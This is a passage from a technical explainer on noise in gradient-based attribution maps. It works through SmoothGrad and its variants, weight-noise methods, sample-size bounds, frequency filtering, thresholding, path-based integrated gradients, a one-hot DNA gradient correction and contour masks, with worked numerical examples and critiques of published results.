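| 0.01 | 0.882 | 5.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.607 | 4.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.044 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 1.00 |

None of these gradients is correct for every purpose. If x moves from 0 to 0.03, the output rises by 0.130, of which the ripple accounts for 0.100. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 0.18, which is closer than the 0.037 predicted by the smoothed gradient with σ = 0.05. If x moves from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.974. The smoothed gradient is now closer, predicting 1.22, while the plain gradient predicts 6. The plain gradient is so far off because the ripple can never change the output by more than 0.1 from its starting value.

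Choosing σ therefore means choosing the scale at which to describe the model. Studying the effect of invisible changes to an image requires a small σ, while studying large changes in brightness requires a larger one. A larger σ also widens the explanation gap between the surrogate and the original network.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

The link between the averaged gradient and the surrogate depends on keeping the gradients' signs until after the averaging. For example, f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At x = 0, half the noisy copies give −1 and half give 1, so the signed average is 0. This matches the slope of the surrogate, which has its lowest point there. Taking absolute values first would give an average of 1, even though the surrogate is flat at that point.

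With several features, the average of absolute values may not be the gradient of any function. The gradient of f = x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), and its absolute value is (|x₂|, |x₁|). Where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, the first score changes at a rate of −1 as x₂ increases, and the second changes at a rate of 1 as x₁ increases. In a gradient these two rates must be equal, and averaging over noise doesn't make them equal.

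Taking absolute values after averaging does less harm, because it only hides the sign. Smilkov and colleagues recommend choosing whether to do it based on the dataset. In images of white digits on black, a positive gradient is evidence for the class, so the sign is useful. In ordinary photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give opposite signs, and taking absolute values produced clearer maps.

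Another variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, averages the squares of the gradients. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, also analyse VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

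In the ripple example with σ = 0.05, this gives 13.94 = 1.49 + 12.45. About 89% of the squared score therefore comes from how much the derivative varies nearby, and the rest comes from the surrogate's slope. A pixel may be bright in a squared map because the model's response to it is erratic rather than strong in one direction.

Seo and colleagues go further and argue that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expand it as a Taylor series, which in one dimension begins

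SG(x) ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + …

and they point out that no term in it corresponds to smoothing. But for a function like the ripple, the higher-order terms together are the smoothing. At x = 0 and σ = 0.05 the series runs 6 − 15.6 + 24.4 − 25.4 + …, and these large terms mostly cancel to leave 1.22. The expansion also suits ReLU networks badly. Before any final squashing function, their output consists of flat pieces whose higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the series would predict that noise has no effect.

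### Which frequencies survive

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour generalise the ripple example in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They treat the network's output as a sum of waves in the brightness of a pixel. (These are not the spatial frequencies of the image.) Taking the gradient multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency ω, and Gaussian noise multiplies it by exp(−σ²ω²/2). Together they give each wave the weight

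ω exp(−σ²ω²/2)

For waves of equal height, the slope after smoothing is small at low frequencies, largest at ω = 1/σ and close to zero at high frequencies, as with a band-pass filter. With σ = 0.05, waves of height 0.1 and frequencies 1, 20, 50 and 100 contribute slopes of up to 0.10, 1.21, 0.22 and 0.00004. The wave of frequency 20 contributes twelve times as much as the wave of frequency 1, although both change the output by the same amount. A smoothed map therefore emphasises one frequency band of the model's behaviour, and doubling σ halves the frequency at the centre of that band.

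Even the sign of a score can depend on σ. The function −x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a plain gradient of 4 at zero and a smoothed gradient of −0.78 at σ = 0.05. The same paper shows SmoothGrad maps of photographs in which the scores of many pixels changed sign as the noise increased.

The three researchers also state that SmoothGrad-Squared can rank one pixel above another at one noise level and below it at a different level. They prove this with two hypothetical pixels that contribute equally but at different frequencies. The higher-frequency pixel ranks first when there is little noise, but more noise reverses the order.

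The formula for squared gradients in that proof doesn't hold in general. For the wave 0.1 sin(50x), it implies that the squared score shrinks to zero as σ grows. The true average at the origin falls from 25 toward 12.5, because squared slopes can't cancel. The proof's conclusion still holds. For f = 4x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂), the squared gradients at the origin are 16 for x₁ and 25 for x₂, so x₂ ranks higher. Averaging with σ = 0.05 changes them to 16 and 12.5, which puts x₁ first.

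Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour offer two remedies. The first automatically chooses the noise level σ whose band best matches the frequencies present in the model, measured by cosine similarity. The second, SpectralLens, computes squared maps over a range of σ and averages them, so that the result does not depend on a single band.

They tested both by adding pixels to an image or deleting them in order of their attribution scores. With a good map, the model's confidence should rise quickly as pixels are added, giving a high insertion score, and fall quickly as they are deleted, giving a low deletion score. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer, choosing σ automatically improved the squared map's insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412 and its deletion score from 0.209 to 0.170. SpectralLens had a better deletion score still, at 0.149. With ResNet50, however, the ordinary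 squared map had the best deletion score, at 0.157, compared with 0.169 for SpectralLens and 0.187 for the automatic choice of σ.

The remedies make maps more consistent by taking a decision away from the user, but the evidence that they also make maps more accurate is mixed. The automatic choice relies on the doubtful formula for squared gradients. SpectralLens still requires the user to choose which noise levels to include and how to weight them.

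### Perturbing the weights

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) perturbs the network instead of the image. It multiplies every weight by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, and computes the gradient map of the altered network. It repeats this and averages the maps. FusionGrad adds noise to the input and the weights at once.

They arrived at this through a different explanation of why SmoothGrad works. They noticed that the recommended noise of 10–20% pushes many images across the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, and that accuracy falls noticeably. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from this boundary, where the output is steepest, and not only by cancelling fluctuations. If so, a SmoothGrad map at the usual settings partly describes how the network handles images it misclassifies.

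Adding noise to the weights moves the decision boundary instead of the image. Bykov and colleagues increase this noise until accuracy loses about 5% of its margin over random guessing. For example, a classifier with ten equally common classes and 90% accuracy is 80 percentage points above guessing, so the noise should lower its accuracy to 86%. For FusionGrad, they fix the input noise at 10% and increase the weight noise until the two together cause the same 5% drop.

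The researchers tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs unrelated to the digit's class, so the network had no reason to use the background. Localisation, the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall in a box around the digit, was 0.73 for the plain gradient map, 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for FusionGrad. The methods differed more in stability. When the researchers perturbed the image slightly, the largest change in the map was 0.059 for SmoothGrad, 0.022 for NoiseGrad and 0.015 for FusionGrad. A correlation-based measure of faithfulness rose only from 0.34 for the plain map to 0.37 for FusionGrad. These results suggest that weight noise makes a map more stable, but they give little evidence that it brings the map much closer to what the model uses.

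A NoiseGrad map is the gradient of the average output of the perturbed networks. This resembles averaging over networks trained from different random starts, but requires no retraining. However, the perturbed copies all come from one trained network, so they may miss solutions that a new training run would find. In a linear model, the averaged weights equal the original ones, so suppressor variables remain in the NoiseGrad map, as they do with SmoothGrad.

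Some of this averaging may be possible without random samples. The derivative of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so it acts as a gate that is closed or open. If the value entering the ReLU is 0.1 and the noise in that value has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gate is open in 84% of the draws, so its average is 0.84. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) softens the gates with a formula, which avoids the repeated passes. It also combines the result with SmoothGrad and FusionGrad. Softening each gate separately generally gives a different map from averaging the whole network, because gates in successive layers tend to open and close together.

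### How many samples an average needs

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a map for a photograph of a dog settled at around 50 to 70 samples. Bykov and colleagues consider 10 samples sufficient for NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, although in their examples NoiseGrad's maps kept improving up to 25.

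An attribution map can look stable while its individual scores are still uncertain. In the ripple example with σ = 0.05, the derivative has a standard deviation of about 3.5 across the noisy copies. The average of 50 copies therefore has a standard error of 3.5/√50, or about 0.5, while the true value is 1.22. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,250 copies. A viewer mentally pools neighbouring pixels and may not notice these errors, but the errors matter to anyone who ranks individual genes or measurements.

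Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, give a general formula for the number of samples. If a score always lies within a range of width R, then

m = (R² / 2t²) ln(2/δ)

samples keep its average within t of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The derivative of the ripple function lies between −4 and 6, so R is 10. For an error of at most 0.5 with 95% probability, the formula gives 738 samples. About 190 would do in practice, since the formula allows for the worst distribution possible. For the guarantee to cover all 150,528 features of a photograph at once, with the same R for each, the number rises to roughly 3,120.

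The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples m, so halving it takes four times as many samples. For gradients, the bound on the range R also grows with the size of the network's weights. Binder and colleagues prove that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers in proportion to each input's contribution, has a range of at most 1 whatever the weights are. This result is of limited use for setting m, because the scores sum to at most 1 over the whole image. The average pixel of a large photograph therefore scores less than 0.00001, and for errors that small the formula gives tens of billions of samples.

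### Noise that moves the attributions

Averaging works best when noise makes each pixel's score fluctuate around a fixed value. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found that noise can also shift high scores to other pixels, and averaging then blurs them.

The neural network in this study forecasts the weather over France on a grid of about 2.5 km. The attribution maps showed how forecast rain around Paris depended on the west–east wind high in the atmosphere. With noise below 40% of the wind's range, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the map's centre of mass moved by 10 to 15 km on average. The highest peak moved further, by about 32 km for forecasts one hour ahead. For forecasts five hours ahead, which take five runs of the model, each after the first starting from the previous forecast, the peak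 moved by up to 115 km.

Max-pooling is one likely cause. If noise changes the values in a block from 3, 1, 2 and 0 to 2.4, 1, 2.6 and 0, the gradient moves from the first position to the third, although the output falls only from 3 to 2.6. In attention layers, noise can have a similar effect by changing which parts of the input the network combines.

WassersteinGrad replaces the average with a barycentre, a map that takes location into account. It turns each map into a distribution of positive scores that sum to 1. It then looks for the distribution that one could turn into all the others at the lowest total cost, where moving some of the score costs the amount times the squared distance. Suppose two noisy copies give the rows 0 1 0 0 0 and 0 0 0 1 0. Their average is 0 0.5 0 0.5 0, and turning it into the two rows costs 2 each, or 4 in total. The barycentre is 0 0 1 0 0, which costs 1 each,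 or 2 in total. (The real method adds a small amount of blur to make the computation manageable.)

In this example, the barycentre puts the entire score at a position where neither map had any. That is sensible if both peaks are displaced versions of a single one, but misleading if the model really uses two separate places, because the map then highlights an empty spot between them. Taking absolute values first also loses the signs and the exact link to a surrogate. A second version restores the signs by multiplying the barycentre by the plain gradient map.

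Across 100 episodes of heavy rain, the barycentre was far more stable than SmoothGrad when more noise was added, with a 21-fold improvement on one measure for one-hour forecasts. For five-hour forecasts, its faithfulness score was 0.762 against SmoothGrad's 0.757, a difference well within the margin of error. The barycentre also spread its scores more widely than SmoothGrad, which can make a map more stable. It took about twice as long to compute, at 14.6 seconds per map against 7.4. These results cover one forecasting model and one pair of variables.

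Essafouri and colleagues describe the displaced scores as physically incorrect, but they have no ground truth for where the scores should be. Each map is the correct gradient for its own noisy input. They acknowledge that independent noise at every grid point doesn't resemble real weather. More realistic perturbations might move the scores less, or for reasons that make more physical sense.

### Choosing the noise level

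For photographs, 50 samples with noise of 10–20% are a reasonable start, though Smilkov and colleagues found that the best noise level varies from image to image. The percentage is the noise's standard deviation, σ, relative to the range of values that enter the network. Standard ImageNet preprocessing rescales brightness to between about −2.12 and 2.64, so σ should be 0.48 to 0.95. Computing 50 samples takes roughly 50 times as long as computing a plain gradient map.

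At these settings, the noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. When Zhou and colleagues applied 20% noise to 1,000 photographs, 12.6% of the pixel values fell outside it. A pure black pixel does so in half the draws. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own σ, which at their recommended setting is the distance to the nearer end of the range divided by 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.22, a pixel at 0.9 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets no noise. The share of out-of-range values indicates how much the surrogate depends on inputs the network never encounters, but it doesn't measure the error in the map. AdaptGrad also uses a different surrogate for every image, which makes it harder to compare maps between images.

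Computing a speckled map twice with different random draws can help show whether more samples or more noise would smooth it. If the two maps differ, the average has not converged and more samples will help. If they match and the specks remain, σ may be too small. The specks may also come from strided convolutions or suppressor variables, in which case no amount of noise will remove them.

Too much noise shows in the network's predictions as well as in the map. If the network no longer assigns most noisy copies to the original class, the map describes a region where it has stopped recognising the object. Confidence alone is an unreliable guide, because it can rise again as noise increases. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour found that adding noise to ImageNet photographs made ResNet50 less certain, as it should, but beyond some point made it more certain again. They set their maximum noise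 just below that point. Bykov and colleagues found that localisation with NoiseGrad improved until the noise on the weights reached about 0.4. Beyond that, the networks could no longer classify and the maps became noisy again.

Another check is to compare the maps for two classes in a photograph that contains both objects, such as a monkey and a spoon. Each map should highlight a different object. If the maps become more similar as σ increases, the noise has probably erased the distinction.

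Because rankings and signs can reverse, computing maps at several noise levels, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, is safer than picking the one that looks best. Sarpong and Commey count the distribution of the perturbations among the assumptions that define an attribution, so a published map should come with its σ, the number of samples and the step at which any absolute values or squares were taken. A feature that stands out at only one noise level may still be real. The ripple in the example is part of the function, but it is visible only when σ is small.

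## Denoising by filtering, thresholding or changing the path

SmoothGrad needs dozens of passes through the network, and its random sampling makes the map vary slightly between runs. Other denoising methods always give the same map for the same input. They filter fine detail out of the gradient, discard weak scores, or change how integrated gradients accumulates its scores.

### Filtering out high frequencies

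A very simple filter replaces each score with the average of that score and the one to its right. Suppose a network uses only the third of four pixels, with a true score of 4, and striding adds an alternating artefact:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Artefact | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Raw map | 1 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Filtered map | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

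The last pixel pairs with the first. The artefact disappears because each neighbouring pair of +1 and −1 averages to zero. But the true score of 4 becomes two scores of 2, one of them on a pixel the network ignores. An isolated score contains every frequency in equal strength, so any filter that removes high frequencies also removes part of the score.

Muzellec and colleagues developed the filter FORGrad after tracing high frequencies to pooling and striding. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes the waves above a cut-off frequency and transforms the rest back. In the four-pixel row, deleting only the highest-frequency wave gives −1, 1, 3, 1. This removes the artefact again, but it also shrinks the true score to 3 and gives the other three pixels scores. Real cut-offs can be much lower; in one illustration the best was 10 cycles per image, so in a photograph 224 pixels wide,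 every remaining wave is at least 22 pixels long.

The filtered gradient still has an exact meaning. If P stands for the filter, then P∇f(x) is the gradient of

f(x + Pδ)

with respect to δ, at δ = 0. It describes how the output responds to changes that one smooths before adding them to the photograph. The cut-off therefore sets a spatial scale, whereas σ in SmoothGrad sets a scale of brightness.

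### FORGrad's scores and its choice of cut-off

Muzellec and colleagues choose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method. They try a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keep the one with the highest average insertion score minus deletion score, which they call faithfulness. They then test it on 1,280 other photographs. The results for ResNet50 were:

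| Method | Faithfulness without filter | Faithfulness with filter | Seconds per 100 maps, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 / 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 / 48.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 / 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42.1 / 40.9 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 / 40.6 |

The filter itself takes almost no time. RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records the output, scored higher at 0.41 but took 626 seconds. These times exclude the search for a cut-off, which is done once and then reused for all later images. Filtering helped less in a vision transformer, where the plain gradient map's score rose only from 0.09 to 0.10.

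The researchers chose FORGrad's cut-off to maximise the same score they then used to compare it with other methods. They made the comparison on new photographs, so the gains are not just luck with particular images. The procedure did not guarantee a gain on these photographs either. The search included the option of not filtering, so filtering could never lower the score on the original photographs, but on the new ones it lowered the score for integrated gradients in ConvNeXt from 0.11 to 0.07. The evidence that FORGrad usually raises this score in convolutional networks is sound.

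The selection weakens the comparison with methods that weren't tuned in the same way. It also makes a higher score weaker evidence of a more faithful map, since tuning can exploit quirks of the score. A fairer comparison would also tune SmoothGrad's σ on the first set of photographs.

A separate metric would show whether the improvement extends beyond the score that guided the search. One such metric, μFidelity, measures how well a map's scores predict the fall in output when random sets of pixels are removed. Filtering hardly changed it; for the plain gradient map, it went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues reply that μFidelity favours high frequencies, because meaningless scattered dots scored 0.31 and meaningless smooth blobs only 0.14. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves the improvement without independent support. The filtered maps were mostly more stable under small perturbations,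 but this is expected of smoother maps whether or not they are more faithful.

The original score also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. With random noise in place of zeros, the plain gradient map still gained 0.11, but SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03, so the result for plain gradients looks more robust. A stronger test would fix the cut-off in advance and use data with known ground truth.

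### Setting low scores to zero

Thresholding keeps the strongest scores and sets the others to zero. Keeping only the top score in the raw row 1, −1, 5, −1 gives 0, 0, 5, 0. This doesn't spread scores to neighbouring pixels, but the remaining 5 still includes 1 from the artefact.

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, use a percentile rule to clean Grad-CAM maps:

L′(p) = L(p) if L(p) ≥ T, and 0 otherwise

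L(p) is the score at pixel p, and T is the value below which θ percent of the scores fall. For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, θ = 10 removes about 5,000 pixels. Fusion-CAM then combines the cleaned map with one from Score-CAM, which masks the image with activation maps from inside the network and records the resulting class score.

They measured average drop, the percentage by which the network's confidence falls when the map masks the photograph (lower is better). On ImageNet it was 13.73% without a threshold, 13.25% with θ = 10 and 15.72% with θ = 50, so thresholding contributed little. Most of the improvement came from how the method combines the two maps. Grad-CAM already sets negative scores to zero, so the 10% rule changes nothing where these make up a tenth of the map.

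The main results match the θ = 10 row of this comparison, so the researchers seem to have chosen the threshold using the test images. This matters little here, because even without a threshold Fusion-CAM beat the best competing method, at 16.34%. Percentile rules also have a more general weakness, because they remove the same share of pixels from a clean map as from a noisy one.

### Thresholding at every layer

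Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that thresholding the finished map comes too late. They hypothesize that networks do not filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. A ReLU passes on any positive value, whether or not it matters for the answer, so the gradient can flow back to irrelevant pixels. Repeated multiplication in the backward pass can then amplify these small gradients from layer to layer.

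To test whether gradients highlight useless pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced a 10 by 10 corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a network. Accuracy hardly changed, but the plain gradient maps still gave the corner nonzero scores. Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful. However, a network can respond to pixels that carry no information about the class. The gradient is exact, so a nonzero score in the corner shows that the output does respond to those pixels.

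In another experiment, the researchers switched off activations inside the network. Activations on the object affected the decision more than those on the background, but the network seemed to pass on both kinds about equally often. They judged how often each kind was passed on by eye and left the measurement for later work.

Their method, Rectified Gradient, changes the backward pass. Let a be the output of a ReLU and R the gradient that arrives from the layer above. The ordinary backward pass sends R on if a > 0. Rectified Gradient sends it on only if

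a × R > τ

and otherwise sends back zero. The threshold τ is a chosen percentile of these products within the layer, often the 98th. At the input, the method multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel values and keeps only positive results.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the rule with f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ at the values (3, 2, 1, 0). The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, it is a₂, which raises the output most. The largest activation (a₁) and the largest gradient (a₄) would be poor choices. The rule also discards a₃, which has by far the largest effect, because that effect is negative. A Rectified Gradient map therefore shows evidence for the class but omits evidence against it. In the suppressor model f = x₁ − x₂, an input of (6, 5) gives products of 6 and −5, so x₂ is missing from the map even though the model depends on it.

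The percentile has to be high. Most activations are zero, so τ stays near zero between the 20th and 80th percentiles, and the maps hardly changed across that range. With τ = 0, the method equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, and other researchers have proved that guided backpropagation partly just reconstructs the image. Above the 95th percentile, the map of a butterfly shrank to the spots on its wings.

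On CIFAR-10, Rectified Gradient assigned less attribution to the background than the other methods did, even after Kim and colleagues thresholded the other methods' finished maps. They also replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. Average accuracy was 0.539 for Rectified Gradient, 0.541 for gradient times input and 0.556 for random rankings (lower is better). When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, Rectified Gradient did much better, with a loss of 0.338 against 0.393 for the next best method. So the method seems good at finding pixels that are unnecessary for the task, but only slightly better than simple alternatives at finding the most important ones.

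### Changing the path

Integrated gradients moves every feature from the baseline to the input at the same rate, and it accumulates noise wherever the gradient is erratic along that path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the model's gradients to choose the path instead. At each step, it finds the features with the smallest absolute derivatives, for example the lowest 10%, and moves only those towards their input values. It skips features that have already reached those values, so features with steep gradients move after the others.

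The function f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ shows the effect, with the output rising from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 3 at an input of (1, 1). On the straight path, x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 1. At the baseline the derivatives are 1 and 0, so the guided path moves x₂ first. The output stays at 0 while x₂ moves, then rises to 3 as x₁ moves, so the scores are (3, 0). Both sets of scores add up to 3. The guided map is sparser, but it gives x₂ a score of 0, although setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 3 to 1.

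A guided path is also slow to compute, because each step depends on the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports 31.7 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.6 for ordinary integrated gradients.

Their own method, ERIG, keeps the straight path and takes 2.0 milliseconds per step. It changes how the features share the output change at each step. If gᵢ is the derivative for feature i, its share is

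wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

and its score is the sum, over all steps, of its share times the change in output. Here τ is a temperature that controls how evenly the features share. For derivatives of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.94 and 0.06 at τ = 3, but 0.57 and 0.43 at τ = 30. Myana and colleagues prove that a higher temperature tightens the limit on how far small changes to the input can shift the shares, and they recommend τ = 3.

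These shares are never zero. For the function f = x₁ with an unused second feature x₂, the derivatives are 1 and 0, yet x₂ receives 42% of the output change at τ = 3. Ordinary integrated gradients would give it zero. The ranking is still correct, since x₁ scores higher, but the size of an ERIG score does not show how much a feature contributed.

### ERIG's noise and faithfulness results

To measure noise, Myana and colleagues adapted two estimators from image processing. The simpler one multiplies each 3 by 3 block of the map by the weights

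1 −2 1
−2 4 −2
1 −2 1

and adds up the results. The sum is zero for a flat area or a straight vertical or horizontal edge, and ±16 for a checkerboard of 1 and −1. The average squared sum, divided by 36, estimates the noise variance s². The measure is the log-inverse noise variance:

LINV = −log₁₀(s²)

so a higher value means less noise. On ResNet101, integrated gradients scored 6.6, Guided Integrated Gradients 8.0, SmoothGrad 10.1 and ERIG 16.8.

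ERIG's large lead on LINV exaggerates how much cleaner its maps are. LINV depends on the size of the scores as well as their pattern, so dividing a whole map by 10 raises LINV by 2, even though the picture looks the same after rescaling the colours. ERIG splits each output change among about 150,000 features, often fairly evenly, so its scores are tiny. LINV also kept rising with temperature after faithfulness had peaked, and a uniform map would have an infinite LINV.

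An older measure avoids the problem of scale. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 and then average the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. After rescaling, the row 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 has one nonzero difference and the row 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 has seven, however large the original scores were.

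ERIG was about as faithful as its strongest competitors, leading them by an average of 0.44% on ImageNet and trailing them by an average of 0.40% on photographs of pets. It improved on ordinary integrated gradients in several tests. For example, it raised the insertion score on ResNet101 from 0.395 to 0.489. But an earlier method that divides each output change in proportion to the squared gradients reached 0.492, so squaring the gradients probably accounts for most of that gain.

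Myana and colleagues also tried restoring the sign of the gradient in each share. On ResNet101, this raised the map's overlap with the object from 0.16 to 0.25 but lowered the insertion score from 0.489 to 0.311. The signed map looked more plausible because background scores of opposite sign cancelled along the path, even though the network still responded to some of those pixels.

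## Building known structure into the explanation method

Filters and thresholds remove whatever fits a general idea of noise. A more specific approach starts from something known about the input, the model or the reader, and constrains the explanation to be consistent with it. Like denoising, this leaves the network unchanged. A map based on a false assumption can look as tidy as one based on a true assumption, so each kind of knowledge needs its own check.

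### The encoding of DNA

DNA is usually given to neural networks in one-hot form. Each position in the sequence becomes four numbers, one for each base (A, C, G and T), with a 1 for the base present and a 0 for the others. The four numbers always add up to 1, so every real sequence lies on a flat surface called a simplex.

Training and test data both lie on the surface where A + C + G + T = 1, and nothing constrains the network's behaviour elsewhere. For example, adding 7 × (A + C + G + T − 1) to a network's output would not change its prediction for any sequence, because the added term is always zero, but it would add 7 to all four derivatives. A plain gradient map can therefore contain a component that has no effect on any prediction. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, identified this source of noise and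 derived a correction.

They split the gradient G at each position into a part along the simplex and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular direction, scaled to length 1, is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), so the perpendicular part is

(G · n) n = ¼ (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

This is the mean of the four derivatives, μ, repeated four times. Removing it leaves

G_corrected = G − μ

If the four derivatives are (2.0, 1.5, 1.8, 1.9), their mean is 1.8 and the corrected values are (0.2, −0.3, 0.0, 0.1). If the sequence has an A at this position, the score for the base present falls from 2.0 to 0.2. The predicted effect of mutating A to C is −0.5 both before the correction (1.5 − 2.0) and after it (−0.3 − 0.2). A mutation lowers one of the four inputs encoding the base by 1 and raises another by 1, so adding the same amount to all four derivatives doesn't change the predicted effect.

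The gradient in this example points 84° away from the simplex. Large angles are common in real networks. Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 60° at 5–15% of the positions in a map, and above 30° at 20–40%. Networks that started training with larger random weights had more large angles.

To test the correction against ground truth, the researchers built 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 bases and inserted motifs, short patterns that proteins bind to. The networks had to recognise sequences that contained three to five motifs from a small core set. The researchers trained four types of convolutional network 50 times each from different random starts, and computed attribution maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a method related to integrated gradients. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the true motif positions on all three measures.

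Real genomic data has no such ground truth, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 slightly different networks instead. The correction helped most where the angles were large. Averaging cancels random variation between networks, so this result supports the idea that the removed component is random, though the average map could still be wrong. The example maps from larger published models are weaker evidence because the researchers picked sequences that had large angles and looked convincing after correction.

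This operation both denoises the map and uses prior knowledge. It takes a single line of code, works on a finished map and removes what its inventors call noise. Mathematically it is a linear filter, like FORGrad, but it keeps the directions along the simplex, whereas FORGrad keeps the low spatial frequencies. The encoding, which people knew before they trained any network, determines what to remove, so there is no cut-off to tune. The encoding also guarantees that the removed component cannot affect the output for any valid sequence, whereas the detail that FORGrad removes might affect the output for some photograph.

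Adding up the four numbers at every position checks the assumption, which fails if a dataset codes an unreadable base as four zeros. Blanking the A in the example should lower the output by about 2.0 according to the original gradient and by 0.2 according to the corrected one. If the output falls by 2, the corrected gradient fails to show how the model responds to missing data. In silico mutagenesis, which substitutes each base in turn and records the new output, provides a separate check on the corrected map. It doesn't need the correction because its inputs always stay on the simplex.

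### Masks and contours

Photographs obey no such exact equation, but neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same object. One way to use this is to search for a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trace mask search to two "deletion games" that Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017. The goal of one is to find the smallest deletion that makes the class score drop sharply, and the goal of the other is to find the largest deletion that barely affects it.

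An unrestricted search can find scattered pixels that happen to fool the network. A smoothness penalty makes such masks expensive. In a simple version, the search for a small deletion minimises

f(x with m deleted) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ |mᵢ − mⱼ|

where mᵢ is the share of pixel i that the mask deletes, and the last sum runs over pairs of neighbours. Used as masks, the earlier rows 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 delete equally many pixels, but the scattered one has six more jumps. With λ₂ = 0.1, it wins only if it lowers the class score by at least 0.6 more.

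Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, restrict the shape itself. Their mask is the inside of a single closed curve around a movable centre. The distance from the centre to the curve in direction θ is, apart from a step that keeps it within limits,

r(θ) = r₀ + Re Σₖ wₖ e^(ikθ)

where Re means the real part and k runs from 1 to 5. Thirteen numbers describe the whole mask, compared with 50,176 for a free mask on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The method adjusts them to minimise

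−cos(e_keep, e) + cos(e_delete, e) + λₐ × area + λᵣ Σₖ k²|wₖ|²

Here e is the network's internal representation of the photograph, e_keep is the representation after blurring everything outside the curve, and e_delete is the representation after blurring everything inside it. The cosine measures how similar two representations are. The last term favours round shapes because it penalises a wave with five bumps 25 times as heavily as a wave of the same height with one.

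When the contour method explained a ResNet50 on 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, 60% of its attribution fell on the annotated objects. Smooth Mask, an older method that optimises a pixel mask, reached 51%. On 100 ImageNet photographs and the same type of network, Smooth Mask led by 81% to 78%. These figures measure plausibility, and they favour compact regions because most objects are compact. The evidence on faithfulness is weak. The contour method scored 0.050 for ResNet50, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. For DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, the paper gives 0.045 in one place and −0.033 in another.

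The curve also has to be visible from its centre in every direction, which rules out holes and deep notches. Suppose a network recognises a ring with an outer radius of 2 and an inner radius of 1. A contour that covers the whole ring must include the hole, which makes up a quarter of the highlighted area. Elongated objects are also hard to cover, and Karimzadeh and colleagues show a case in which even four contours together failed to cover the objects. One can test whether the shape constraint is the problem by comparing the contour with a free mask of the same area. If the free mask preserves the output much better, the evidence probably doesn't fit inside a single rounded region. The free mask may also be exploiting quirks of the network, so it helps to check whether it still does better under a different kind of blurring.

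### Wavelets

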